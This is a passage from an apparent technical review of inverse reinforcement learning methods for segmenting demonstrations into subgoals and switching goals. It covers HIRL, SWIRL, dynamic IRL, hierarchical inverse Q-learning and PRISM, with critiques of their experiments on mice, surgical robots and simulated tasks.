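HIRL fixes this by adding progress bits to the state, one for each subgoal, which all start at 0. Bit $i$ becomes 1 when the agent enters region $\rho_i$, if bit $i-1$ is already 1. The agent in the corridor can now tell "cell 4, no key" from "cell 4, with key" and learn a different action for each.

Remembering the full history would require a number of states that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The bits require far fewer. Because they must turn on in order, three bits can take only four of their eight possible values (000, 100, 110 and 111). With $k$ subgoals, the enlarged state space is $k+1$ times the original size.

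HIRL then runs maximum-entropy IRL on the enlarged state. Writing $v_t$ for the progress bits at step $t$, the probability of a demonstration becomes

$$P(\tau)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)^\top\theta_f + v_t^\top\theta_s\Big)$$

where $\theta_f$ holds the weights on ordinary features $f$ and $\theta_s$ the weights on the bits. A positive weight on a bit pays the agent at every step after it has reached that subgoal, so it has a reason to get there quickly.

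This formula uses the same feature weights in every subtask, so it can represent "get the key, then the door" but not "speed matters on the way to the key and quietness matters on the way back". The paper also describes learning a separate local reward for each setting of the bits, which would let priorities change between subtasks. A linear reward would need features that combine the bits with the ordinary features to do the same.

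Solving each subtask independently would avoid the bits, but it would ignore what the subtasks have in common. For example, cells far from both goals are bad in either subtask. In the two-goal grid, agents trained with HIRL's rewards learned faster than agents trained on each subtask separately.

### Parking, pinball and a doubtful table

The parking experiment used five demonstrations. A simulated car had to stop between two parked cars, pointing within 15 degrees of the right direction, and its steering angle randomly shifted by 5 degrees one time in ten. HIRL found two intermediate subgoals, one for getting the car into position and one for turning it before reversing. Krishnan and colleagues then trained a car on the reward HIRL had learned, using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. After 1,250 practice episodes, it parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for plain maximum-entropy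 IRL. A policy that only copied the demonstrators' actions succeeded 17% of the time.

Hiding the car's velocity made the difference much larger, because the remaining observations didn't show which stage of the manoeuvre the car was in. HIRL's progress bits provided the memory needed to keep track of the stage. After 2,000 episodes, the car succeeded 86% of the time with HIRL and less than 10% of the time with plain IRL or copying.

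The paper's summary table cannot support the claim that HIRL's rewards lead to learning up to six times as fast, because some of its figures look like copying errors. The table measures learning speed by the total reward an agent collects over training. Plain IRL scores 299.556 on both a motion-planning grid and parking, and HIRL scores 514.113 on both. The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same two tasks, 10.976 and 109.76, differ only in the position of the decimal point.

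The table's other measure, the best expected reward at any point in training, doesn't repeat across tasks in this way, but it is still worth treating as rough. In the third column, the researchers used the subgoals and the remembered progress but skipped IRL, instead rewarding the agent for being close to the next subgoal.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Plain IRL | Subgoals without IRL | HIRL |
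|---|---|---|---|---|
| First motion-planning grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Second motion-planning grid | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| Two rooms, out and back | 1.09 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| Parking | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Parking, velocity hidden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If these figures are right, most of the benefit comes from the subgoals and the memory. Adding IRL changed the best reward by less than 0.1 in five of the six tasks and lowered it in the sixth. The parking row also suggests that plain IRL nearly matches HIRL when velocity is observable and training is long enough, so HIRL's main advantage there is faster learning.

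Krishnan and colleagues also built two tasks in which they expected HIRL to do badly. In a maze with only one route to the goal, plain IRL already picks out the route. HIRL's extra states gave the agent more to learn, so learning was 60% slower than with plain IRL. In a pinball game, the ball's motion changed every time it hit something, so HIRL found a new subtask at every bounce. It again learned more slowly than plain IRL, although its best reward was higher (0.72 compared with 0.42).

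All these tests measure whether a learned reward helps an agent complete a task for which the researchers already know what counts as success. The results are useful for training robots, but they are weaker evidence of what the demonstrators valued, because a reward can work well for training without being the one the demonstrators had, and a subgoal may be only a means to the final goal.

### What counts as a change

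In Pinball, the motion changes without a change of subtask. A subtask can also change without a change in motion. If someone in the corridor picks up a letter in cell 5 without breaking stride, their motion follows the same rule before and after, so HIRL finds no transition. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the recorded positions don't show the pickup. Adding a feature that records what the person is carrying would help.

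Transition-state clustering depends heavily on this first pass because the later steps can only group or remove the points it finds. Krishnan and colleagues therefore assume that the first pass may mark false transitions but never misses a real one. Starting with too many transitions is safer than starting with too few, provided there are enough demonstrations to show which ones recur.

The clusters also have to be far enough apart. Two subgoals that are close together in place and time may merge into one, which removes a distinction that the reward may need. A subgoal that people reach in very different ways may split into several, which adds a progress bit that some demonstrators never turn on. As with the mixtures of goals in the previous section, a fit can merge some clusters and duplicate others, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

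Failed attempts cause a related problem. A surgeon may try two or three times to insert a needle, and 30 recordings of knot tying contained 25 such repetitions. Transition-state clustering merges two successive segments if they follow nearly the same path after it adjusts for differences in speed. The analyst has to choose how similar the paths must be. In the needle tasks, Krishnan and colleagues based this threshold on the distance between insertion points, so that the algorithm would merge repeated tries at one point but not first tries at successive points. Choosing that threshold required knowledge of the task that the algorithm could not have supplied.

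### Pooling demonstrations with different orders

HIRL's most restrictive assumption is that everyone reaches the same subgoals in the same order. According to the review *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), transition-state clustering requires an order that is partially consistent across demonstrations. The 80% rule allows for some inconsistency because it keeps a subgoal even if a few people skip it, but it doesn't help when the demonstrations include two different ways of doing the task.

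Suppose ten people in the corridor each have an errand at both ends. Five reach cell 1 on step 3 and cell 7 on step 9. The other five reach cell 7 on step 3 and cell 1 on step 9. If we cluster the transitions by place and time, we get four clusters: cell 1 early, cell 7 late, cell 7 early and cell 1 late. Each comes from half of the demonstrations, so the 80% rule deletes them all and leaves no subgoals. If we lower the threshold to 50%, all four remain, and the method then requires a sequence of four subgoals that nobody followed.

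Clustering by place alone finds two subgoals that every demonstration visits, which hides the fact that people visit them in different orders. The method still has to choose one order. Suppose it puts the left subgoal first. When the people who go right first reach cell 7, their first bit is still 0, so the second bit cannot turn on. They finish in cell 1 with only one of their two errands recorded. The original problem of pooled goals also remains within a single stage of the task, because at the start, when both bits are 0, five people leave cell 4 to the left and five to the right.

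An uneven pool can cause a less obvious error, because the segmentation still looks clean. If nine people go left first and one goes right first, the majority's clusters easily pass the threshold and the tenth person's disappear. That person's progress bits never turn on, because the person reaches each end at the wrong time, and the demonstration still enters the IRL step as if it showed ordinary behaviour at the start of the task.

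If all the demonstrations were successful, each should end with every bit equal to 1. If some don't, we should look at the order in which those demonstrators visited the regions before trusting the reward.

HIRL doesn't sort demonstrations by goal or order, so the analyst has to sort them first. The starting clusters that Snoswell and colleagues use for whole demonstrations may be enough. In this corridor, with positions counted from −3 to +3 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum of positions is about −4.6 for people who go left first and +4.6 for the others, so k-means would easily separate them. HIRL could then find subgoals within each group, but each group would have fewer demonstrations, and a rare order may not have enough to distinguish real transitions from noise. Researchers who use HIRL as a baseline for tasks with several contexts have had to modify it to take context labels.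 A reward machine, an automaton that tracks relevant history, can represent several permitted orders directly.

A hand-designed state can also avoid a fixed order. *Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Motion Capture Data* (Prakash, 2019) applied HIRL's idea to recordings of people setting a table. The top level of the hierarchy records how many cups, plates and other items are on the table and on the shelves, so either the cup or the plate can come first. In cross-validation, the system succeeded 84% of the time on average at the middle levels and 83% at the top. These results show that local rewards can work in a known hierarchy, but the study didn't test whether an algorithm could have discovered that hierarchy.

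### A separate reward for each subtask

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, developed the approach into sequential windowed IRL, which learns a local reward for each subtask. The 2019 journal article of the same name, *SWIRL*, gives the reward for subtask $i$ as a penalty for distance from the next subgoal's centre $\mu_i$:

$$R_i(s) = -(s-\mu_i)^\top C_i\,(s-\mu_i)$$

The matrix $C_i$ determines how much each kind of distance matters. Maximum-entropy IRL can learn it from full demonstrations. When the recording shows only states, as a video might, the method sets $C_i$ to the inverse of the covariance of the states in that subtask, so features that varied less carry more weight. If a cutting tool stayed within about 1 mm of a line but varied by 20 mm along it, being 1 mm off the line carries the same penalty as being 20 mm short of the target.

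That shortcut treats consistency as a sign of importance, but demonstrators may keep a feature steady because the equipment prevents them from varying it. The researchers acknowledge that the shortcut is not true inverse reinforcement learning and may capture properties of the environment along with the reward.

They tested this by changing the parking simulation after the demonstrations, so that turning right also made the car accelerate. With 100 demonstrations, copying the demonstrators worked 95% of the time in the original task but never in the new one. The state-only version of sequential windowed IRL lost 16%, more than the versions that used true IRL. Subgoals such as "be in this position before reversing" are still useful when the car handles differently, but not if a new obstacle blocks one of them, because the agent cannot move on to the next reward until it has reached the current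 subgoal.

The researchers also used a da Vinci surgical robot to pick up a sheet of gauze and pull it flat. From 15 demonstrations, the algorithm found four segments: reaching, grasping, lifting and straightening. The score was a running measure of how uneven the gauze was, and values closer to zero were better. When the robot copied the demonstrations as a single task, it never grasped the gauze and scored −7,591. Copying each segment separately allowed it to complete the task and score −3,516. Practising for 100 more trials with the learned rewards improved the score to −3,110.

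As in the HIRL table, dividing up the task brought most of the improvement. The rewards contributed less, and they depended on the robot first copying the demonstrations. Without this, it completed only the first two steps.

The local rewards had a clearer role in a cutting task. From five demonstrations of following straight lines marked on gauze, the algorithm separated getting into position from following the line. The reward it learned for following the line depended mostly on distance from the line, so it also applied to curves. In tests on straight and curved lines, 11 of 15 cuts succeeded. On curves with a radius of 3 cm, the robot strayed from the line by 0.57 cm, compared with 3.03 cm when it copied the demonstrations. On the tightest curves, it exceeded the 1 cm tolerance.

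### Inferring subtasks from what actions achieve

HIRL and sequential windowed IRL divide up the task before inferring what the demonstrator is trying to do. Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, do both at once. Each subtask, which they call a skill, has a subgoal and a set of constraints that hold on the way there. The subgoal is a Gaussian region of robot positions, and the constraints are a Gaussian region of features such as contact force.

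To judge whether an action was aimed at a candidate subgoal $g$, the model compares what the demonstrator did with the fastest way of reaching $g$:

$$\varepsilon(s_i,a_i,g)=\frac{Q^{\text{demo}}(s_i,a_i,g)}{V^*(s_i,g)}$$

The numerator is the discounted value of continuing as the demonstrator did until reaching $g$, and the denominator is the value of the best route to $g$. In the corridor with the key, the demonstrator starts in cell 4 and takes the shortest route to cell 1, so the score for cell 1 is 1. They reach cell 7 in nine steps when three would do, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its score is $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. The first step therefore looks like part of a trip to the key. Once the demonstrator turns round, the score for cell 7 is 1.

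The probability that skill $k$ accounts for step $i$ rests on this score and on how well the recorded features $f_i$ fit the skill's constraints:

$$p(o_i\mid k)=\frac{e^{\alpha\varepsilon(s_i,a_i,g_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\varepsilon(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}\;\mathcal N(f_i\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $o_i$ is everything recorded at the step, and $\alpha$ reflects how skilful we take the demonstrator to be. The sum in the denominator runs over the states visited in that demonstration, each of which is a possible subgoal. In the Boltzmann policy used so far, the sum runs over the available actions instead.

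As before, the number of skills is not fixed in advance. Under the prior, a step's probability of joining an existing skill is proportional to that skill's size, and it has a small probability of starting a new one. With 101 steps and the usual concentration parameter $\eta$ set to 1, a step joins a skill that contains 50 of the other 100 steps with probability 0.50 and starts a new skill with probability 0.01. The algorithm starts from random assignments and repeatedly redraws the subgoals and then each step's skill, given the current values of everything else. This method, called Gibbs sampling, produces likely explanations of the data without checking every possible one.

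Force distinguishes many subtasks that look the same from position alone. In a simulated test, a robot approached a box, pushed it off a table, carried on to a turning point and came back. Willibald and Lee compared the full model with one that used only the features and one that used only subgoals. Accuracy is the percentage of moments when the method gave the right subtask. The average also includes four scores for whether it found whole segments.

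| Method | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Features and subgoals together | 89.3 | 79.2 |
| Features only | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Subgoals only | 41.8 | 37.9 |

The features-only model grouped the movements before and after the push together because the forces were similar, and missed the turning point. The subgoals-only model, an earlier method that evaluates each action separately, assigned most of the movement to a single subtask. The combined model performed best, but its average score was only about two points higher, and the comparison used a single demonstration.

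In the harder test, a real robot arm had to grip and lock a storage box, tensioning one set of springs and later compressing another. From three demonstrations, the model found the five phases that the researchers expected. Its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 61.5% for a method that detects sudden changes in force and 55.6% for one that approximates the path with straight lines. Both other methods divide each demonstration separately, so the result supports looking for patterns that recur across demonstrations. The comparison didn't include transition-state clustering or HIRL, so it doesn't show that the new model improves on either.

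The segmentation also helped the robot notice mistakes. Willibald and Lee recorded 62 runs, 40 of which went wrong in one of four ways, such as a slide locking too early. In their test, a detector that used the expected forces for each skill identified every kind of failure and raised no false alarms. The same detector without segmentation missed two kinds completely and raised a false alarm on every successful run. This is good evidence that the segments capture something useful about the task, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of where one subtask ends.

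The learned reward is 1 for reaching the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The constraints describe how the demonstrators behaved on the way, and the robot uses them to detect deviations, but the model doesn't estimate how much the demonstrators cared about each constraint. Its Gaussian regions can represent a linear relationship, such as a force that rises in proportion to the distance a spring moves, but not a curved one.

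The model also still needs demonstrations that agree. It deletes any skill that is missing from even one demonstration and arranges the rest in a common sequence. When the robot meets an unfamiliar failure, it stops and requests a new demonstration, which it adds as a branch at the point of failure. The robot can then handle alternative courses of action, but only because the timing of its request shows where each new demonstration belongs.

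## Goals that change during a demonstration

When Willibald and Lee's robot stopped to ask for help, it marked the point where the demonstrator changed goals. Most recordings have no such marker. A mouse in a maze may set off for water, lose interest halfway and go home, while another goes home first and drinks later. Neither sorting whole demonstrations nor assuming a fixed sequence of subtasks can separate these goals.

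A method for such data must infer the context at every step, but a single step is weak evidence because demonstrators make mistakes. Goals usually last a while, so the steps before and after are also evidence. The four methods below differ mainly in what they assume about how goals change. All four compute the demonstrator's policy as if the current reward would last forever, so none of them can represent a mouse that drinks now because it expects to go home soon.

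### Weights that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that motives rise and fall gradually, as thirst does. Their method, dynamic IRL, writes the reward at time $t$ as a weighted sum of $K$ "goal maps":

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad w_{k,t}=w_{k,t-1}+\varepsilon,\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

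Each map $u_k$ assigns a reward to every state, and the weight $w_{k,t}$ determines how much that map contributes to the reward at time $t$. The weights follow a random walk, and a small $\sigma$ makes sudden jumps unlikely. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and the weights with the maps fixed. It must compute a new policy for every time step because the reward changes over time.

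The main advantage is that several motives can be active at once. For example, a tired, slightly thirsty mouse might choose a route home that passes the water. A model that allows only one context at a time would need an extra context for that combination.

The method's main weakness is that it fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, which assumes that everyone changes goals on the same schedule. Suppose ten people in a long corridor start walking towards the left end and turn round one at a time, the first after one step, the second after two, and so on. Each person changes goals abruptly, but the share who want the right end rises by a tenth at every step, so the fitted weights shift gradually from one goal to the other. A smooth curve from this method is therefore not evidence that any individual changed gradually.

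Ashwood and colleagues' main data came from a maze experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, which has become the standard test for these methods. Two groups of ten mice roamed a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth's 127 nodes form a branching tree with the home cage at the root. One group was short of water and could drink at a port in one of the dead ends, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had no port and was not short of water.

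To get demonstrations on a common schedule, Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, 200 from the thirsty group and 207 from the other. The trips averaged about 20 one-second steps. For the thirsty mice, dynamic IRL found a water map and a home map, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. For the other group, it found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave a low reward to home and higher rewards to many places in the maze. Dynamic IRL predicted held-out trips much better than methods with one fixed reward. Because the researchers had selected similar trips, they could not show how well it would predict the mice's behavior during the rest of the night.

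### A Markov chain over contexts

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* instead assumes abrupt switches in its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The context follows a Markov chain that starts in context $k$ with probability $\Pi_k$ and moves from context $j$ to context $k$ with probability $\Lambda_{jk}$. Switches can happen at different times in different demonstrations.

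If we knew the contexts $k_0,\dots,k_n$, the log probability of the contexts and actions in a demonstration would be

$$\log\Pi_{k_0}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\Lambda_{k_{t-1}k_t}+\sum_{t=0}^{n}\log\pi_{k_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

EM averages this over the possible contexts, weighting each by its probability under the current model. As with whole demonstrations, each term has its own parameters, so EM updates each term's parameters separately.

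The weights come from two passes through each demonstration. The forward pass computes $f_t(k)$, the probability of the actions up to step $t$ together with being in context $k$ at that step. The backward pass computes $b_t(k)$, the probability of the later actions given context $k$ at step $t$:

$$f_t(k)=\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_j f_{t-1}(j)\Lambda_{jk},\qquad b_t(k)=\sum_j\Lambda_{kj}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,b_{t+1}(j)$$

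The forward pass starts from $f_0(k)=\Pi_k\,\pi_k(a_0\mid s_0)$ and the backward pass from $b_n(k)=1$. The responsibility of context $k$ for step $t$ is then

$$z_t(k)=\frac{f_t(k)\,b_t(k)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\,b_t(j)}$$

For example, suppose people in the corridor step towards their goal with probability 0.9 and keep the same goal from one step to the next with probability 0.9. We are 90% sure that someone wants the right end, and then they step left. Allowing for a change of mind before the step lowers our belief in "right" to $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. The step itself lowers it further:

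$$\frac{0.82\times0.1}{0.82\times0.1+0.18\times0.9}=\frac{0.082}{0.244}\approx0.336$$

If goals could not change, the answer would be 0.5. The backward pass also uses the person's next move to revise the probability that they wanted the right end during the first leftward step. This probability falls to 0.10 if they step left again and rises to 0.70 if they step right. The model therefore tends to treat a single step left as a slip and two in a row as a change of goal.

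The same two passes give the probability $z_t(j,k)$ that the demonstrator was in context $j$ at step $t-1$ and context $k$ at step $t$, which is proportional to $f_{t-1}(j)\,\Lambda_{jk}\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\,b_t(k)$. The updates are

$$\Pi_k\leftarrow\text{average of }z_0(k),\qquad \Lambda_{jk}\leftarrow\frac{\sum_t z_t(j,k)}{\sum_t z_{t-1}(j)}$$

where the average and the sums cover all the demonstrations. The new $\Lambda_{jk}$ is the expected number of moves from $j$ to $k$ divided by the expected number of moves out of $j$, including those that stay in $j$. This is the best choice because a sum $\sum_k c_k\log\Lambda_{jk}$, whose probabilities must add up to one, is largest when they are proportional to the counts $c_k$.

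### Solving for the reward

To update the rewards, the method works backwards from the frequencies of actions. Under a Boltzmann policy with $\beta=1$, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a)$ minus a term that is the same for every action in state $s$. The method also assumes that $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Combining the two gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+c(s)$$

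Here $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the demonstrators took action $a$ in state $s$, counting only the steps the algorithm drew for that context according to their responsibilities. The demonstrators' choices don't determine the constant $c(s)$, because it is the same for every action. The least-squares solution with the smallest norm makes the rewards in each state average zero.

In the corridor with a reward for each step right and an equal penalty for each step left, the future value is the same after either step, so the discounted terms cancel. The logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 are −0.105 and −2.303, and their average is −1.204. Subtracting the average from each gives rewards of 1.10 and −1.10, the same weights that produced a 0.9 chance of stepping right in the earlier example.

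This is called a closed-form solution because each state requires only a small set of linear equations. The algorithm must still repeat the calculation across the states until $r$ and $Q$ are consistent, but it doesn't need gradient ascent. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a slower version estimates the same quantities from recorded transitions.

A separate reward for every action in every state can reproduce any action frequencies, so a good fit is evidence for the policy but weak evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing that reward. The estimates also need plenty of data in each state. If nobody took a particular action in a state, its raw log probability there is minus infinity.

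### Are the switches really abrupt?

The paper compared the two methods on a 5-by-5 grid where a simulated agent starts in one corner and tries to reach the opposite one. Each time the agent hits a barrier, it has a 30% chance of switching between continuing and giving up. If it is still continuing after eight steps, it has a 50% chance of giving up. Given enough of the 1,024 simulated walks, hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted held-out actions almost as well as the agent's true policies did. Dynamic IRL gained little from a second goal map.

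The comparison of recovered policies was less one-sided. The paper measures EVD as the mean squared gap in value across states, so its figures are on a different scale from those in earlier sections. On the main goal, dynamic IRL reached 2.97 at its best setting, well below the 5.58 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Dynamic IRL had trouble with the policy for giving up, on which hierarchical inverse Q-learning scored 6.39.

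Hierarchical inverse Q-learning made better predictions for both groups of mice on the selected maze trips. Under a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the model with two contexts scored best for each group. The researchers named the contexts "thirsty" and "tired" for the first group, and "exploring" and "tired" for the second. They concluded that a step function may describe the changes in goals better than a smooth curve.

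The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. On the grid, their solver beat dynamic IRL even when each method had only one reward, so part of its advantage didn't come from switching. The solver gives each action its own reward, while dynamic IRL's maps reward only states. The researchers also ran their method from ten starting points and kept the one with the best score on the test set, which inflates that score. A fairer test would use the same reward solver with both kinds of change.

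A third dataset is better evidence for discrete contexts. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the rewarded spout changed whenever a mouse was choosing well. The fit had three contexts. In "exploitation", mice stayed with a spout that gave water and left one that didn't, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged", they chose almost at random after an error. In "exploration", they usually switched spouts regardless of the last result. Exploration occurred mostly just after the rewarded spout had changed. The model was given the mice's recent choices and results but not the times of these changes, so this pattern is a partly independent check on the fit. Two contexts would also have been reasonable by the same criterion, but the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret.

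### Switching at the right place

If goals follow an ordinary Markov chain, a switch is as likely in an empty passage as at the water port. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the switching probabilities depend on the state, so $\Lambda_{jk}$ becomes $\Lambda_{jk}(s_t)$. Their method is named SWIRL but is unrelated to Krishnan and colleagues' sequential windowed IRL, which has the same name, so it is called switching SWIRL here.

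Suppose someone in the corridor spends a step picking up the key in cell 1, and we are 99% sure they wanted the left end until then. They now step right. With the fixed chain from the earlier example, our belief that they want the right end is only 0.52. If the model has learned that 95% of people change goals after picking up the key, the belief is 0.99, so we can detect the switch after one step to the right instead of several.

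Switching SWIRL also lets each reward depend on the last $L$ states. This matters at the water port, which gives at most one drink every 90 seconds. A reward based only on the current position is the same whether the animal has just arrived at the port or is lingering there. The method treats each recent sequence of states as one larger state, which is simple but scales poorly with $L$. With 127 nodes and $L=2$, a full table has $127^2=16{,}129$ entries, and each further step of history multiplies that by 127.

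Ke and colleagues tested the two additions separately on simulated walks of 500 steps, in which an animal alternated between home and water and received a reward at the water once per visit. State-dependent switching was enough to divide the walks correctly, but only the full model, with $L=2$, recovered the rewards accurately. The full model was expected to do best because the simulation was built to include both features. It still gave reasonable results when the researchers scrambled up to 30% of the training states and actions.

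They then used the thirsty mice's raw recordings, cut into 238 stretches of 500 steps, without selecting similar trips. The full model predicted held-out stretches best and found three contexts, named water, home and explore. Visits to the port came near the end of water segments. In the explore context, the model assigned a mouse already at the port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which fits the 90-second rule even though the model wasn't given that rule. It still assigned 0.7 to reaching the port from elsewhere, so the context names are only approximate.

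Using histories of three and four states improved the predictions further but divided the stretches in nearly the same way. Adding a fourth context mostly split exploration into two similar parts, so it didn't change the account of what the mice were doing either.

Longer histories don't always help. In another dataset, mice wandered around an empty arena while software labelled their behaviour as grooming, sniffing and so on. State-dependent switching improved the predictions, but adding the previous state to the reward made them worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because they merged repeated labels when preparing the data, so the "previous" behaviour was recent in some cases and much older in others. They also compared the learned rewards with dopamine recordings. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across the five contexts, which gives some outside support for two or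 three of them and very little for the weakest.

Ke has since helped make a case for gradual change. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue that a single label can't describe an animal that sniffs while it walks, so they model behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable movement patterns. On recordings of freely moving mice, their mixtures matched human labels better than a leading switching model did. But the team didn't infer rewards from those recordings, and their maze analysis started from segments that an earlier algorithm had labelled water, home or explore. The results support using mixtures to describe movement, but they don't show whether goals mix in the same way.

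### A network that remembers

Some reasons for switching build up over a long time. An animal may give up after its sixth obstacle, when the first five lie far outside any practical window of recent states. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the demonstration at every step. Their method, PRISM, uses the network's output $g_t(k)$ as the weight on context $k$:

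$$z_t(k)=\frac{g_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j g_t(j)\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

EM then trains the network to reproduce these responsibilities and refits each reward with the solver from hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The network has about 50,000 parameters, and fitting the maze data took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. Users don't have to choose a history length, but PRISM has no backward pass, so its standard network cannot use a later step to identify an earlier one as a slip.

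To test the memory, Sheng and colleagues gave a simulated agent a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier adds one to the counter, and the chance of switching goals is 15% times the count, up to 90%. The counter returns to zero after a switch. PRISM had the best held-out score, slightly better than that of hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

EVD is the average gap in value, so lower is better. The paper's text also says PRISM had the lowest EVD for both goals, but its table contradicts this.

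| Method | Main goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Same reward solver, one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy, one reward | 5.32 | 6.67 |

The single reward did best on the main goal and worst on giving up. We would expect this if it mostly fits the more common goal, as it did in the uneven corridor. Splitting the data helps with the rarer goal, though here it slightly reduced accuracy on the common one. PRISM's lead over the Markov chain on the main goal, 0.11, is small compared with the variation between test runs. Its lead on giving up, 0.52, is slightly larger than that variation. This is modest evidence that the network's memory helps, in an experiment that Sheng and colleagues designed to require memory.

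In the labyrinth, PRISM again found water, home and explore contexts. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for switching SWIRL. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.52 and 0.48 for a typical action.

The robot experiment used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The researchers converted the camera images into 2,048 discrete states and the arm's movements into 32 discrete actions. With four contexts, PRISM divided the recordings into segments of approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The held-out score rose from −1.81 with two contexts to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. Sheng and colleagues displayed four contexts because with five or more, the segments became very short and captured brief adjustments of the gripper.

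### What PRISM's score measures

A forecast of an action must use only what came before it, as switching SWIRL's forecasts do. Its test score, $\log\sum_k f_n(k)$, equals the sum of the log probabilities that these forecasts gave to the actions taken. The maze's transitions are deterministic, so they add nothing to the score.

As Sheng and colleagues describe PRISM's experiments with discrete states, the network uses the current state and the current action to choose the weights on the contexts, and those contexts then supply the probability of that same action. The figure of −0.65 is therefore not a pure forecast and is not directly comparable with −0.73.

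In an extreme case, someone in the corridor steps left or right by tossing a coin. A forecast made before each step can do no better on average than give each direction a probability of one half, for a log-likelihood of −0.69 per step. But if the model has one context that always steps left and another that always steps right, a network that is given the step can pick the matching context every time and get a perfect score of zero, although the person has no goals.

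Adding contexts makes the advantage larger. The probabilities in a real forecast add up to one across the possible actions. If the weights can depend on the action, the score for each action can use the context that gives it the highest probability, and the results can add up to as much as $K$. This can raise the average score by up to $\log K$ over the best real forecast. For example, with 32 equally likely actions and four contexts, each context could spread its probability evenly over a different eight actions, which would raise the score from $-\log 32$ to $-\log 8$, a gain of $\log 4$.

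The scores on the robot data follow this ceiling closely:

| $K$ | Labyrinth score | Robot score | Robot gain over $K=1$ | $\log K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 | – | – |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The match doesn't prove that the leak caused the gains. A model without the leak could also gain nearly $\log K$, but only if the history revealed the upcoming context at almost every step and the contexts used almost entirely different actions. With the leak, a gain that large requires only the second condition. The leak would also explain why the score kept rising after the contexts stopped making sense, and why one of the four readable contexts, closing the gripper, nearly describes an action.

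In the labyrinth, the gains are far below the ceiling. The researchers penalised the network there for changing its weights quickly, which makes it harder for the network to pick a new context for every action. They used no such penalty on the robot data.

The training procedure can also count the same action twice. Suppose the network has learned the correct belief of 0.336 in "right" after the step left in the corridor. PRISM's formula multiplies this belief by the probability of that step again, which lowers it to 0.053. The network then trains towards 0.053, and the next round lowers the belief to about 0.006. Unless the penalties or the limits of the network prevent it, the belief at each step drifts towards the context that best explains that one action.

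Some evidence points the other way. When a transformer, another type of neural network, replaced the recurrent one, three contexts scored −0.871 in the labyrinth, the same as one reward, so a network that receives the action as input doesn't necessarily learn to use it. Sheng and colleagues also mention a preliminary variant that sets its expectations from the previous step's observation and achieved a comparable score, though they give no figures. The main text allows visual features as the network's input, so the robot version may differ from the appendix's description, in which the network takes states and actions.

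It is easy to test this directly by giving the network the current state and only the *previous* actions, retraining it for each $K$, and comparing the scores again. Until someone publishes that comparison, PRISM's rising scores are poor evidence for more contexts, and its lead over switching SWIRL is unproven. A learned memory is still a good idea for behaviour that depends on a long history.

### Signs of switching too fast

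All the switching models can fit noise as changes of goal, because an extra switch easily explains an odd action. The clearest sign of this is a segment that ends before the demonstrator could have achieved anything. In the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues' simpler variants switched rapidly and produced water segments that never reached the water port. A few such segments are harmless, because an animal can give up on a real goal, but they shouldn't be the norm.

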